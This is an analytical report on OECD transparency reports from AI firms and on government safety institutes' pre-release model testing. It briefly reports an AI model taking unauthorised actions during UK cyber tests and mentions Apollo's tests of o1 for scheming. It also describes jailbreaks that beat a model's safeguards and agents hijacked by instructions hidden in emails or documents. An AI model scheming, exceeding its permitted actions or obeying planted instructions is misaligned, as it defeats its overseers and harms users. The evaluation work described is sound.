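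At the June meeting, Ema and colleagues showed participants a set of criteria for judging reports, with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly, and the researchers came to share much of their concern. They argue that crude scores would discourage companies from volunteering, and that companies would start writing their reports to score well. They would prefer people to treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and suggest that external audits might belong in a separate scheme.

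The worry about gaming is reasonable, but the objectors were also the people whose reports would have been ranked. Without a way to compare reports, a careful company gets little more credit than a careless one. Bogen and colleagues similarly observe that companies that file to build a reputation need readers to notice that their practices are better than their competitors', yet companies may resist comparisons that expose their own gaps.

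To help a firm's reputation, a report also needs an audience, and that audience seems small. Bogen and colleagues received 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The team recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The respondents probably follow AI governance more closely than most people, so awareness is likely to be lower among ordinary business customers. Some specialised firms that might have benefited from filing thought the framework was meant for developers of foundation models.

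Small firms have a somewhat different reason to file. Bogen and colleagues found that some used their reports to advertise their knowledge of compliance and gain visibility on the OECD's website. A consultancy with fewer than ten staff may think it worth a few days' work to appear on the same list as Microsoft.

Salesforce has given the most enthusiastic account of the benefits. Paula Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, wrote it in a July 2026 guest post for the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Her main complaint is that countries define risk and transparency differently, which makes compliance harder for companies that operate in many of them. She argues that a common framework would give those companies one way to describe their practices. The argument makes sense for a firm that sells software to businesses around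 the world, but Salesforce helped to develop version 2.0 and so is not a neutral judge of it.

Cohere was less enthusiastic early on. MLex reported that in February 2025 Sara Hooker, then the company's vice president of research, told an audience in Paris that the interesting part of the Hiroshima commitments was "standardizing some of the questions to ask". She doubted how far anyone could act on voluntary commitments in the long term.

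### What volunteers can show about the industry

Organisations choose whether to report, so the share of reporters that follow a practice can differ from the share of the industry that does. In the October batch, 20 of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents (77%) report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents. The share among all companies that build or deploy agents is probably lower, because a company with nothing to describe has less reason to report. No matching survey covers the companies that did not report, so it is hard to know how much lower.

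Changes in which organisations report also distort comparisons over time. Suppose all 25 organisations in the first round used outside testers, all 16 that returned still did, but only nine of the 19 newcomers did. The share using outside testers would fall from 100% to 71%, even though none of the returning organisations had stopped. Comparing the 16 returning organisations with their own earlier answers would be a better way to measure change, though the new questions make even that difficult.

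Not filing a report is weak evidence of bad practice. Someone who read only the May pledges would have thought Anthropic had dropped out, and a company that never files may publish detailed system cards elsewhere. There is little evidence about why Meta or xAI stayed out. They could have been legally cautious, had a low opinion of the scheme or lacked interest.

Most of the 35 reports have little bearing on government testing, since organisations such as a transport operator or a preparatory school have no leading-edge model for an institute to examine. The relevant reports are those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and perhaps Cohere's and an older one from Amazon. With so few reports, reading what each company wrote about its tests is more useful than calculating percentages.

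## What do the reports say about testing, and can readers check it?

Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito wrote the OECD's September 2025 analysis of the first 20 reports. They summarised the organisations' answers under the questionnaire's seven themes and called the results "preliminary insights". Bogen and colleagues rightly call the analysis descriptive, since it covers what organisations wrote about their testing. A company that tested badly would still look good in it if it wrote well.

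### Testing in the first 20 reports

Many of the 20 organisations said they used red-teaming or other adversarial testing, according to the OECD's summary of its analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Many also used AI tools to help find risks. The organisations combined measurements with expert judgement. Some assessed particular applications, while others tried to assess risks to society as a whole. Organisations also described secure test environments and staged releases, in which a company gives a new system to a few users first and watches for problems.

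Developers of highly capable models also reported capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company has to add safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 report gives an example from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with a "Critical" score needs them before the company develops it any further. Because the score determines what the company must do next, outsiders who don't know it can't tell whether the company followed its own rule.

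The OECD found that larger technology firms focused more on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. This is plausible, because such tests need specialists and computing power. But large firms also have more people to write about testing, so it is hard to tell from the reports alone whether they test better or just describe their testing more fully.

None of the ten findings is specifically about external evaluators. The closest finding is that "engagement with academia and government is common", while engagement with civil society is less developed. Engagement could mean that a government institute spent weeks testing an unreleased model, or that the company's policy staff attended a consultation meeting.

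The findings also contain hardly any numbers and refer instead to "many" organisations or "a small number", largely because version 1 used open questions. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment piece for the news service MLex, also attributed the wide variation between the reports partly to the unstructured form. Hersey still saw some common trends, including companies' emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

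The OECD claimed more in its press release than this evidence supports. It began by announcing that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", and attributed this to the new analysis. Developers may well have been taking such steps, but the analysis relied on their unverified answers, so it could establish only that they said they were.

Some of the evidence is also not public. The OECD found that companies with consumer products publish model or system cards, but companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Those business customers may therefore know a lot about a company's testing that readers of its report cannot look up.

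### Figures on AI agents from 2026

OECD staff have begun to publish figures with version 2.0. Their post on AI agents covers the 26 of 31 organisations in the October batch that build or deploy them. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 describe how they account for agents when managing risk throughout a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system as well as the model.

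For those eight, the whole system includes the tools and data an agent can use, its memory, the other systems it connects to, and the work it supports. These can matter more than the model. For example, if a company gives a model access to its email and payment system, a stranger could send an email with a hidden instruction to transfer money. The model might follow that instruction even if it had behaved well in a chat window. A test of the model alone could easily miss this.

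A small firm can take this approach. One of the eight is a micro-enterprise (fewer than ten employees) that looks at what each AI tool can connect to and what it "could do without human action".

For these assessments, the OECD highlights threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), reviews of a system's architecture, and analysis of workflows. A team can do all three without running the agent. The figure of eight therefore includes organisations that assess the whole system, but they may not all have tested one.

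It is also hard to tell whether the figure is too high or too low, because an organisation might assess whole systems without mentioning it in a free-text answer, or describe a procedure that its engineers usually skip. Each organisation counts equally, although some have only a few agents for internal research and others have put agents into thousands of product releases. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are counted together with 28 other organisations, so readers can learn little from the percentages about how the largest developers test.

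### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same two questions

The OECD published the 2025 reports of OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 April. Both companies develop leading models, but they gave very different answers to question 1c, on how they test models before moving them beyond development, and question 1f, on how they use outside experts.

In its answer to 1c, OpenAI describes red-teaming by people and by automated systems. It recruits many of the people from its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts in various fields. As an example, the company reports that it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers before releasing GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. For several months, they had access to successive versions of the model at different stages of training and of work on its safeguards.

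OpenAI then mentions the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent groups, METR and Apollo, which it says added "an additional layer of validation for key risks". METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tested how well o1, a later OpenAI model, could work on its own and carry out AI research. Apollo tested o1 for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that its developers or users did not give it. OpenAI refers readers to the o1 system card for both groups' findings.

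The level of detail varies a lot between these testers:

| Testers in OpenAI's answer | Model | Time | Access | Result in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 external red-teamers | GPT-4o | Several months before release | Successive versions of the model | None; link to the system card |
| METR | o1 | Not given | Not given | None; link to the system card |
| Apollo | o1 | Not given | Not given | None; link to the system card |
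| US and UK institutes | Not given | Not given | Not given | None |

OpenAI's report gives the least detail about the government institutes. Under a separate question about working with other organisations, OpenAI says it signed voluntary agreements with both institutes in August 2024 to cooperate on research, testing and evaluation. Readers can't learn from the report which models the institutes tested or what they found. OpenAI says it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides which findings to include.

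Even the GPT-4o example, the fullest part of the answer, describes the effort OpenAI put into testing. The numbers of testers, languages and countries suggest that OpenAI took the work seriously, but they don't show how the model performed. Readers could judge the model's safety much better from results. To use invented figures, the company could have reported that red-teamers made 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and that 300 succeeded before OpenAI improved the safeguards and 20 afterwards.

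Other answers have the same gap. OpenAI lists several kinds of metrics, such as how often its systems flag an output and how much performance differs between demographic groups, but gives no values. It also cautions that a model's behaviour can change after further training, and that a level of risk that is acceptable in one product may be too high in another. Asked how tests lead to action, OpenAI says that red-teamers' findings often result in retraining or new safeguards, but gives no example.

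OpenAI also uses the term "red teaming" for different activities. Question 1c is mostly about people trying to make a model misbehave, but OpenAI's security section describes red teaming with SpecterOps, a security firm, that simulates attacks on the company's own networks and cloud systems. That work could stop someone from stealing a model, but it wouldn't show whether the model would help a user make a weapon. First-round participants asked the OECD for a shared glossary, and this is an example of why they need one.

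OpenAI answers question 1f with only "yes" and a reference to its answer to 1c. That earlier answer identifies outside experts, so the reply is less evasive than it looks.

Anthropic's answer to 1c is one sentence directing the reader to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about the company's safety practices and voluntary commitments. Its answer to 1f, on outside evaluations, refers to the same section. Anthropic mentions the hub in 36 of its 39 answers, and more than 30 answers consist entirely or almost entirely of directions to other pages. The three that don't mention the hub are about incident reports, staff training and telling users that they are dealing with an AI.

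In the summer of 2026, the link led to a list of nine techniques. One is external evaluation, for which Anthropic names UK AISI, CAISI and METR as organisations it has worked with. It gives no model, date or result for their tests. In another section of the hub, Anthropic explains that outside evaluators use an API, a connection through which their software sends requests to the model. Where possible, Anthropic applies settings that prevent it from storing the content. This could help a government tester who doesn't want the company to keep sensitive questions, though Anthropic does not say whether the institutes work this way.

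Microsoft has been about as brief in its own publications. In September 2026 IT Brief UK reported that the company had worked on AI evaluation over the past year with CAISI and with institutes in Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. This comes from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), an annual publication separate from its answers to the OECD. The statement gives more detail than OpenAI did in 2025, since it names four institutes and a rough period, but it does not identify the models or describe the results.

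Naming the tester still has some value, even when the company says nothing else. If OpenAI had falsely claimed that METR tested o1, METR could have publicly denied it. OpenAI's answer to 1c also mentions "cybersecurity firms", but that claim is harder to check because a reader doesn't know which firms to ask.

### When the linked page changes

Anthropic's use of links makes sense because several voluntary schemes call for much the same information. The company can keep one account of its practices on the hub, where it marks which commitments each section relates to, including the Hiroshima Code. For readers who want to know what Anthropic does today, the hub is probably a better source than answers from 2025.

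However, Anthropic updated the hub on 23 July 2026, after filing its report, and several headings no longer match the ones in the report. For instance, Anthropic answered the question about secure testing by referring readers to "Security During External Testing", which is now called "Cybersecurity During External Testing". Most people would still find the section, but some of the content has changed too. The hub now mentions CAISI, a name that did not exist in April 2025, and a compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025.

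In one case, readers can no longer tell from the report and the current version of the page it cites what the company's answer was. The OECD asked whether organisations have a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model. Anthropic pointed to a section titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". The corresponding section is now called "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and none of its eight items mentions insiders. Anthropic may well still have such a programme, and there could be a harmless reason for the edit.

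Links also make it less clear what a company has taken responsibility for. The OECD holds organisations solely responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. If a company answers "please see our Transparency Hub", it could be responsible for everything on the linked page on the day of submission, or only for the page's existence. The OECD keeps the answer but, as far as its published procedure shows, does not keep a copy of the page.

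The wording of OpenAI's report is still there, but the report's two main examples, GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024. OpenAI did not publish its next report until October 2026, so for almost 18 months its answers on testing described increasingly outdated models.

### Comparing the 24 reports

Bogen and colleagues found similar problems across the first 24 reports. They read the reports, ran a survey, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, as well as people from civil society and from major developers and deployers.

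An analysis of the reports found that organisations had interpreted the task in different ways. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. This makes the reports hard to compare with each other and with government tests, because an institute tests a particular version of a particular model. If a company says only that it red-teams its models before release, an institute's result for one of them neither confirms nor contradicts the statement.

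About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to outside material. Some linked to add detail to an answer, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o system card, while others linked instead of answering. Bogen and colleagues describe short, uniform answers that mostly refer readers to other material. They do not name companies, but Anthropic's report closely fits that description. Larger firms tended to link more because they had published more material, and smaller ones more often wrote their answers out in full.

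The developers with the most to report, and the most staff to write it up, sometimes gave less detailed answers than much smaller organisations. Bogen and colleagues suggest that competition and exposure to regulation influenced how developers approached transparency. It may also be safer for a developer to link to a system card that its lawyers have already approved than to write a new summary that might contradict it.

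Large companies that sell software to businesses wrote detailed technical answers about their safety teams and automated testing. Telecommunications and IT services firms explained how AI fits into their existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews, but wrote little about the risks of the most advanced models. Many smaller developers described their testing in detail but said little about governance. This complicates the OECD's finding that larger firms are more advanced, because a small developer's report could be more informative, at least on testing.

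The length of a report is not much of a guide either. In the list of reports that Bogen and colleagues published with their study, Anthropic's has 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. The OECD's questions take up a good part of Anthropic's 10 pages. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections "not applicable". All nine Japanese reports had between 10 and 18 pages, perhaps because the companies had similar ideas about how much to write.

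The study's more serious criticism is that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would help a reader judge how good the work was. Similarly, companies said they had privacy policies but gave little detail about, for example, how they obscure personal details in training data.

Most organisations also did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. "We use independent testers" could mean that a company does so for every model or that it has just signed its first contract with one.

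Companies' wording can make this worse. OpenAI wrote that red-team assessments "may also be carried out periodically", which does not commit it to carrying out any more. On its hub, Anthropic introduces its nine techniques by saying that it "may employ" them. Further down the list, it says more firmly that it has worked with UK AISI and CAISI and that it tests new models thoroughly before release. A careful reader can notice these differences, but someone comparing dozens of reports will probably miss them.

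Bogen and colleagues give exact counts for the scope of the reports, but use only "rarely" and "most" for missing metrics and unclear plans. Another team might have judged differently which metrics were missing or which plans were unclear. The survey's 110 responses add little evidence on whether readers can check the reports, because its 23 questions were mainly about awareness, incentives and usefulness, and none asked directly whether anyone had tried to check a statement in a report. The evidence that the reports are hard to verify therefore comes mainly from reading them, though the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do support that conclusion. The 39 questions that the reports answer are also mostly open and don't request scores, so it would be surprising if the answers contained many.

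### Is it fair to expect more?

A defender of the framework could reply that a report shouldn't be faulted for failing to prove a model safe, because the OECD built the framework to describe practices, not to grade them. Bogen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the OECD designed the framework to document and compare organisations' approaches without evaluating how effective they are, and that this naturally led to broad descriptions.

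The reply answers some of the criticism well. An organisation can describe its testing honestly and usefully without publishing a score, and some scores would help attackers or mean little without pages of explanation. Asking for too much is also risky, because a company that expects a grade has a reason to leave out its failures. First-round participants objected to ranking partly for this reason.

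But the OECD also wanted to make measures for reducing risk comparable, and it is reasonable to hold the framework to that aim. Readers can't compare two companies' testing if one describes a model and the other a general policy, or if one answers the question and the other gives a link. The reply also doesn't excuse organisations that don't distinguish plans from existing practices, because a good description makes clear whether something is happening yet.

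The OECD could have someone confirm basic facts in the reports without judging the companies. To verify that METR tested o1, for example, someone would only need to ask METR, not decide whether the test was good or whether OpenAI was right to release the model. So far the OECD has chosen not to verify such facts, and it tells readers so in a notice above the list of reports.

The reports can be useful even without verification. They give customers and researchers some idea of which risks a company pays attention to, and people can quote them if the company later behaves differently. Bogen and colleagues think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management. They also warn that observers may dismiss the reports as public relations if they can't see how companies carry out the practices described in them.

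### Which problems version 2.0 addresses

The OECD had heard many of these complaints by the time it revised the questionnaire. Version 2.0 deals with the problems of comparison better than with those of evidence:

| Problem in the first round | Change in version 2.0 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations wrote from different viewpoints | They choose a role, such as developer or deployer | Whether a general answer applies to every model |
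| Practices were hard to count | Tick-boxes | How much work lies behind a tick |
| Few metrics | A field for the tools and metrics used | The scores |
| Plans mixed with existing practices | A "not currently implemented" option for controls on agents | The same clear distinction for testing |
| Links in place of answers | More answers on the form itself | Saved copies of linked pages |
| Claims that readers could not verify | A yes-or-no question on whether a safety institute was involved | The institute's name and its confirmation |

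The tick-boxes are an improvement, and the OECD published figures on agents about two months after it released the reports. Links should also cause fewer problems, because a tick stays in the report even if the company later rewrites its website.

A ticked box is no easier to verify than a written description, and it may be harder. OpenAI's paragraph on GPT-4o gave researchers several details to follow up, including the model, the number of testers and how long they had access. A company that ticks "third-party red-teaming" and writes nothing more gives them almost nothing to follow up. Under version 2.0, the quality of the evidence will depend heavily on what companies choose to write in the free-text boxes.

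The question about safety institutes could be the most useful addition for anyone interested in government testing. A "yes" is a specific claim about an identifiable group of public bodies, and those bodies could contradict it if it were false. To learn more, a reader has to check what the institute itself has published about the model.

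## How do government institutes test models before release?

In November 2024 the American and British institutes published an unusually full account of their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they carried out before the company released the model on 22 October. The model is long out of date, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers most stages of the work, and publications from 2026 show how the methods have changed since.

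### Getting access

A developer keeps an unreleased model on its own computers, so an institute needs the developer's permission to test it. The US institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The full agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much access the companies promised or whether an institute needs a company's consent to publish its results.

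The developer then supplies a version of the model, and the choice of version matters a great deal. Developers train models to refuse some requests, which is a model-level safeguard. They also add system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones.

These filters can hide what a model is able to do, so an institute that wants to measure both capabilities and safeguards needs more than one version of the model. CAISI had this kind of access to American models when it compared them with a Chinese one for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It tested capabilities on non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the system-level safeguards turned off. It tested safeguards on public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI left the model-level safeguards on throughout, so a capability score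 could still be too low if a model refused some tasks.

Access can also begin well before a model is finished. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). According to Anthropic, both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before it deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These classifiers are filters that detect and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Repeated testing lets a company fix a weakness and have the same experts attack the repaired version, which isn't possible if the experts see the model only once, just before launch.

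An institute can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer, because the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and anyone can download and run the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without sending any queries to the model's Chinese developer. This gives testers plenty of control, but only after the model is public.

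The institutes had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for what they called a "limited period" before its release. They described their findings as preliminary and wrote that more time and resources could have broadened them.

### Choosing the risks and the tasks

The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. NIST lists only the first three for the institutes' later joint test of OpenAI's o1. Neither test had a separate area for chemical weapons or for the social risks in the Hiroshima Code.

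The institutes included software and AI development in their safety tests because they reasoned that a model could help people make other software more capable, even if it could not finish the work alone. These tests also give some idea of a model's autonomy, because the model has to plan and carry out a long task with little help.

The institutes' simplest method is to ask the model questions with known answers. Another AI model usually grades the responses, and a person who knows the answers checks the grading. These tests are quick to run and easy to repeat, but a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may still be little help to someone whose experiment keeps failing.

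Agent tasks are closer to real use. The model works step by step in a virtual environment with software tools until it succeeds or reaches a limit. For example, CAISI recently tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score depends on how far the attack gets, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

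A model's result on an agent task depends on how long it is allowed to work. A model that fails within 50 steps might succeed within 500, and a determined attacker can keep going. CAISI therefore gives each model it compares the same maximum number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

The institutes also used two methods that depend more on human judgement. In qualitative probing, a scientist watches the model work and looks for strengths and weaknesses that a score would not show. In red-teaming, machine-learning experts try to develop jailbreaks.

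Researchers can run an uplift study to directly measure how much more a person could do with a model's help, which none of these methods does. In such a study, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. On 24 November 2026, the American center released draft guidance on uplift studies for public comment, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Uplift studies measure something more useful than a quiz does, but recruiting and supervising enough participants takes time, which is scarce before a release.

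Finally, the testers need other models' scores for comparison. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes ran the same tasks on the model's earlier version and on OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. If a new model does no better than models already on the market, its release probably adds little danger of the kind being tested. A much higher score would be a reason to look more closely.

### What the institutes found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet

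| Tester | Task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK | "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 29% |
| US | Improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% |
| UK | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |

In the first four rows, the model is roughly level with its competitors or somewhat ahead. In the American cybersecurity tests, the scores amount to 13 challenges solved against 14, so one attempt going differently by chance could have removed the gap. NIST cautions that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The 57% for machine learning is on a different scale, where 0% means no improvement and 100% means the greatest improvement that humans had achieved.

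The British institute had privately developed 32 of the 47 challenges in its set. Private tasks are valuable because public ones, along with their solutions, may be in a model's training data. A high score on a public benchmark could then reflect memory more than skill.

The American institute's biology tests show how much a model's results can depend on its access to tools. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model did about as well as the comparison models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics tools, it did better and sometimes beat the experts. Testing it only without tools would have underestimated its abilities.

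Publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most of the American institute's tests. The British institute, which also used its own jailbreaks, routinely got past them. Both institutes added that other AI systems had shown similar weaknesses and that developers may have further protections against misuse.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, when it could still act on them. The public first saw a summary on 19 November, four weeks after the model came out, and the British institute still withheld its biology results. The summary does not mention any changes Anthropic made in response, so readers can't judge from it how useful the private feedback was.

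The institutes describe their methods in detail in a long technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). It includes the instructions that the American institute gave to the AI model that graded responses in its safeguard tests, so other researchers can check how the institute decided which answers counted as harmful.

Anthropic, not the institutes, decided whether to release the model. The institutes wrote that the safeguard results alone could not establish how risky it was. Anthropic released it even though testers had got past the safeguards. This was probably less serious than it sounds, because the model's scores were modest and its competitors' safeguards were weak.

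### Published tests of 2026 models

The most detailed government test results from 2026 are for Chinese models. CAISI tested two of them after release and assessed a third with UK AISI when the developer was already promoting it publicly.

| Model and developer | Tester | Results published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | CAISI | 1 May | About eight months behind leading US models |
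| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI | July | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | CAISI and UK AISI | 23 July | Well behind leading US models in cyber capabilities |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* is based on nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, CAISI used an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds is:

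p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results of many models on many tasks, then converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI gave the five areas equal weight, so cybersecurity makes up only a fifth of the rating. The result therefore mostly reflects general ability, and the eight-month gap is not a measure of danger.

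CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 lower than DeepSeek did. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included private tasks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

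CAISI is a US government body, so it has an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind. It partly addressed this problem by committing to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones with the most convenient results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public benchmark, which suggests that it was running the model properly. But outsiders can't rerun the private tests, so they have to trust CAISI on those.

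CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was a more complete safety test, covering both the model's ability to build cyberattacks and its safeguards. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without an openly malicious purpose. Testing only the 30 requests would have made the safeguards look much stronger.

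CAISI also tested whether agents could be hijacked by instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept developing new attacks had more success, although GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than the other open-weight models did, and the American models resisted it longer still.

CAISI reported results on cybersecurity, agent hijacking and safeguards, areas where Z.ai had published none of its own. The safeguard results are a best case because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

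Much less is public about Kimi K3. NIST's short joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also used ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The joint study does not name those American models.

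This publication pattern fits CAISI's mandate. NIST says the center's tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and international competition in AI. That explains why CAISI measured how much DeepSeek V4 costs to run and how well it solves problems from school mathematics contests, though neither result is very informative about safety. It also means that some of the most useful government figures on American models, such as the ExploitBench scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are in a report about a Chinese model.

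UK AISI has also published findings about a leading American model, mainly because a test went wrong. Ticong reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### Joint testing exercises

The international network of institutes has also run joint exercises, mainly to improve the tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was already public. They measured its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. In a second exercise, members tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. A third, in 2025, was about AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

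Such exercises can show whether two institutes would get the same result for the same model. If a small change in the instructions or grading moves a score by ten points, a five-point difference between countries' scores is meaningless. The members later used some of this experience to produce NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, a shared list of practices and unsolved problems. The exercises don't replace tests before release, since the members used models that were already publicly available.

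### What the law allows

In the United States, testing is voluntary on paper. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a new arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It has three main steps:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks and a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
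2. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still meet the order's terms. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval. Its scope is narrower than that of CAISI's own work because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

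Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power: export control, which is normally used to keep sensitive technology out of other countries. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), a commentary by a former government legal adviser, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

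Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said this was at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement is now voluntary "in name only". The Center is an advocacy group and a strong critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statement supports much of the argument. A company whose competitor has just lost its best products has an obvious reason to agree to a request. Still, the government has not announced a rule that every new model must pass a test, and a company can't know in advance what would count as passing.

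A White House official said on 3 August that the details of the cyber tests were final (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House did not release the framework document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

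UK AISI depends on companies' cooperation to test models. In September 2026 Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5. The reason for the change is not public. It may be partly that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, or that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests after the incident with Mythos 5. The British government said only that UK AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic.

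The European Union has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a model's release, so the power is better suited to investigating a model on the market than to catching a problem beforehand.

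Japan relies on companies to cooperate. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it has no penalties and does not require companies to submit models for testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute has concentrated on guidance and tools, such as its guide to red-teaming.

In the G7, only the United States and the United Kingdom have a substantial public record of testing leading models before release. Canada and France contribute to the international network's work on methods, as does Italy through the EU. Germany has recently set up an AI Security Institute, but LawAI describes its beginnings as "virtual" and raises open questions about it.

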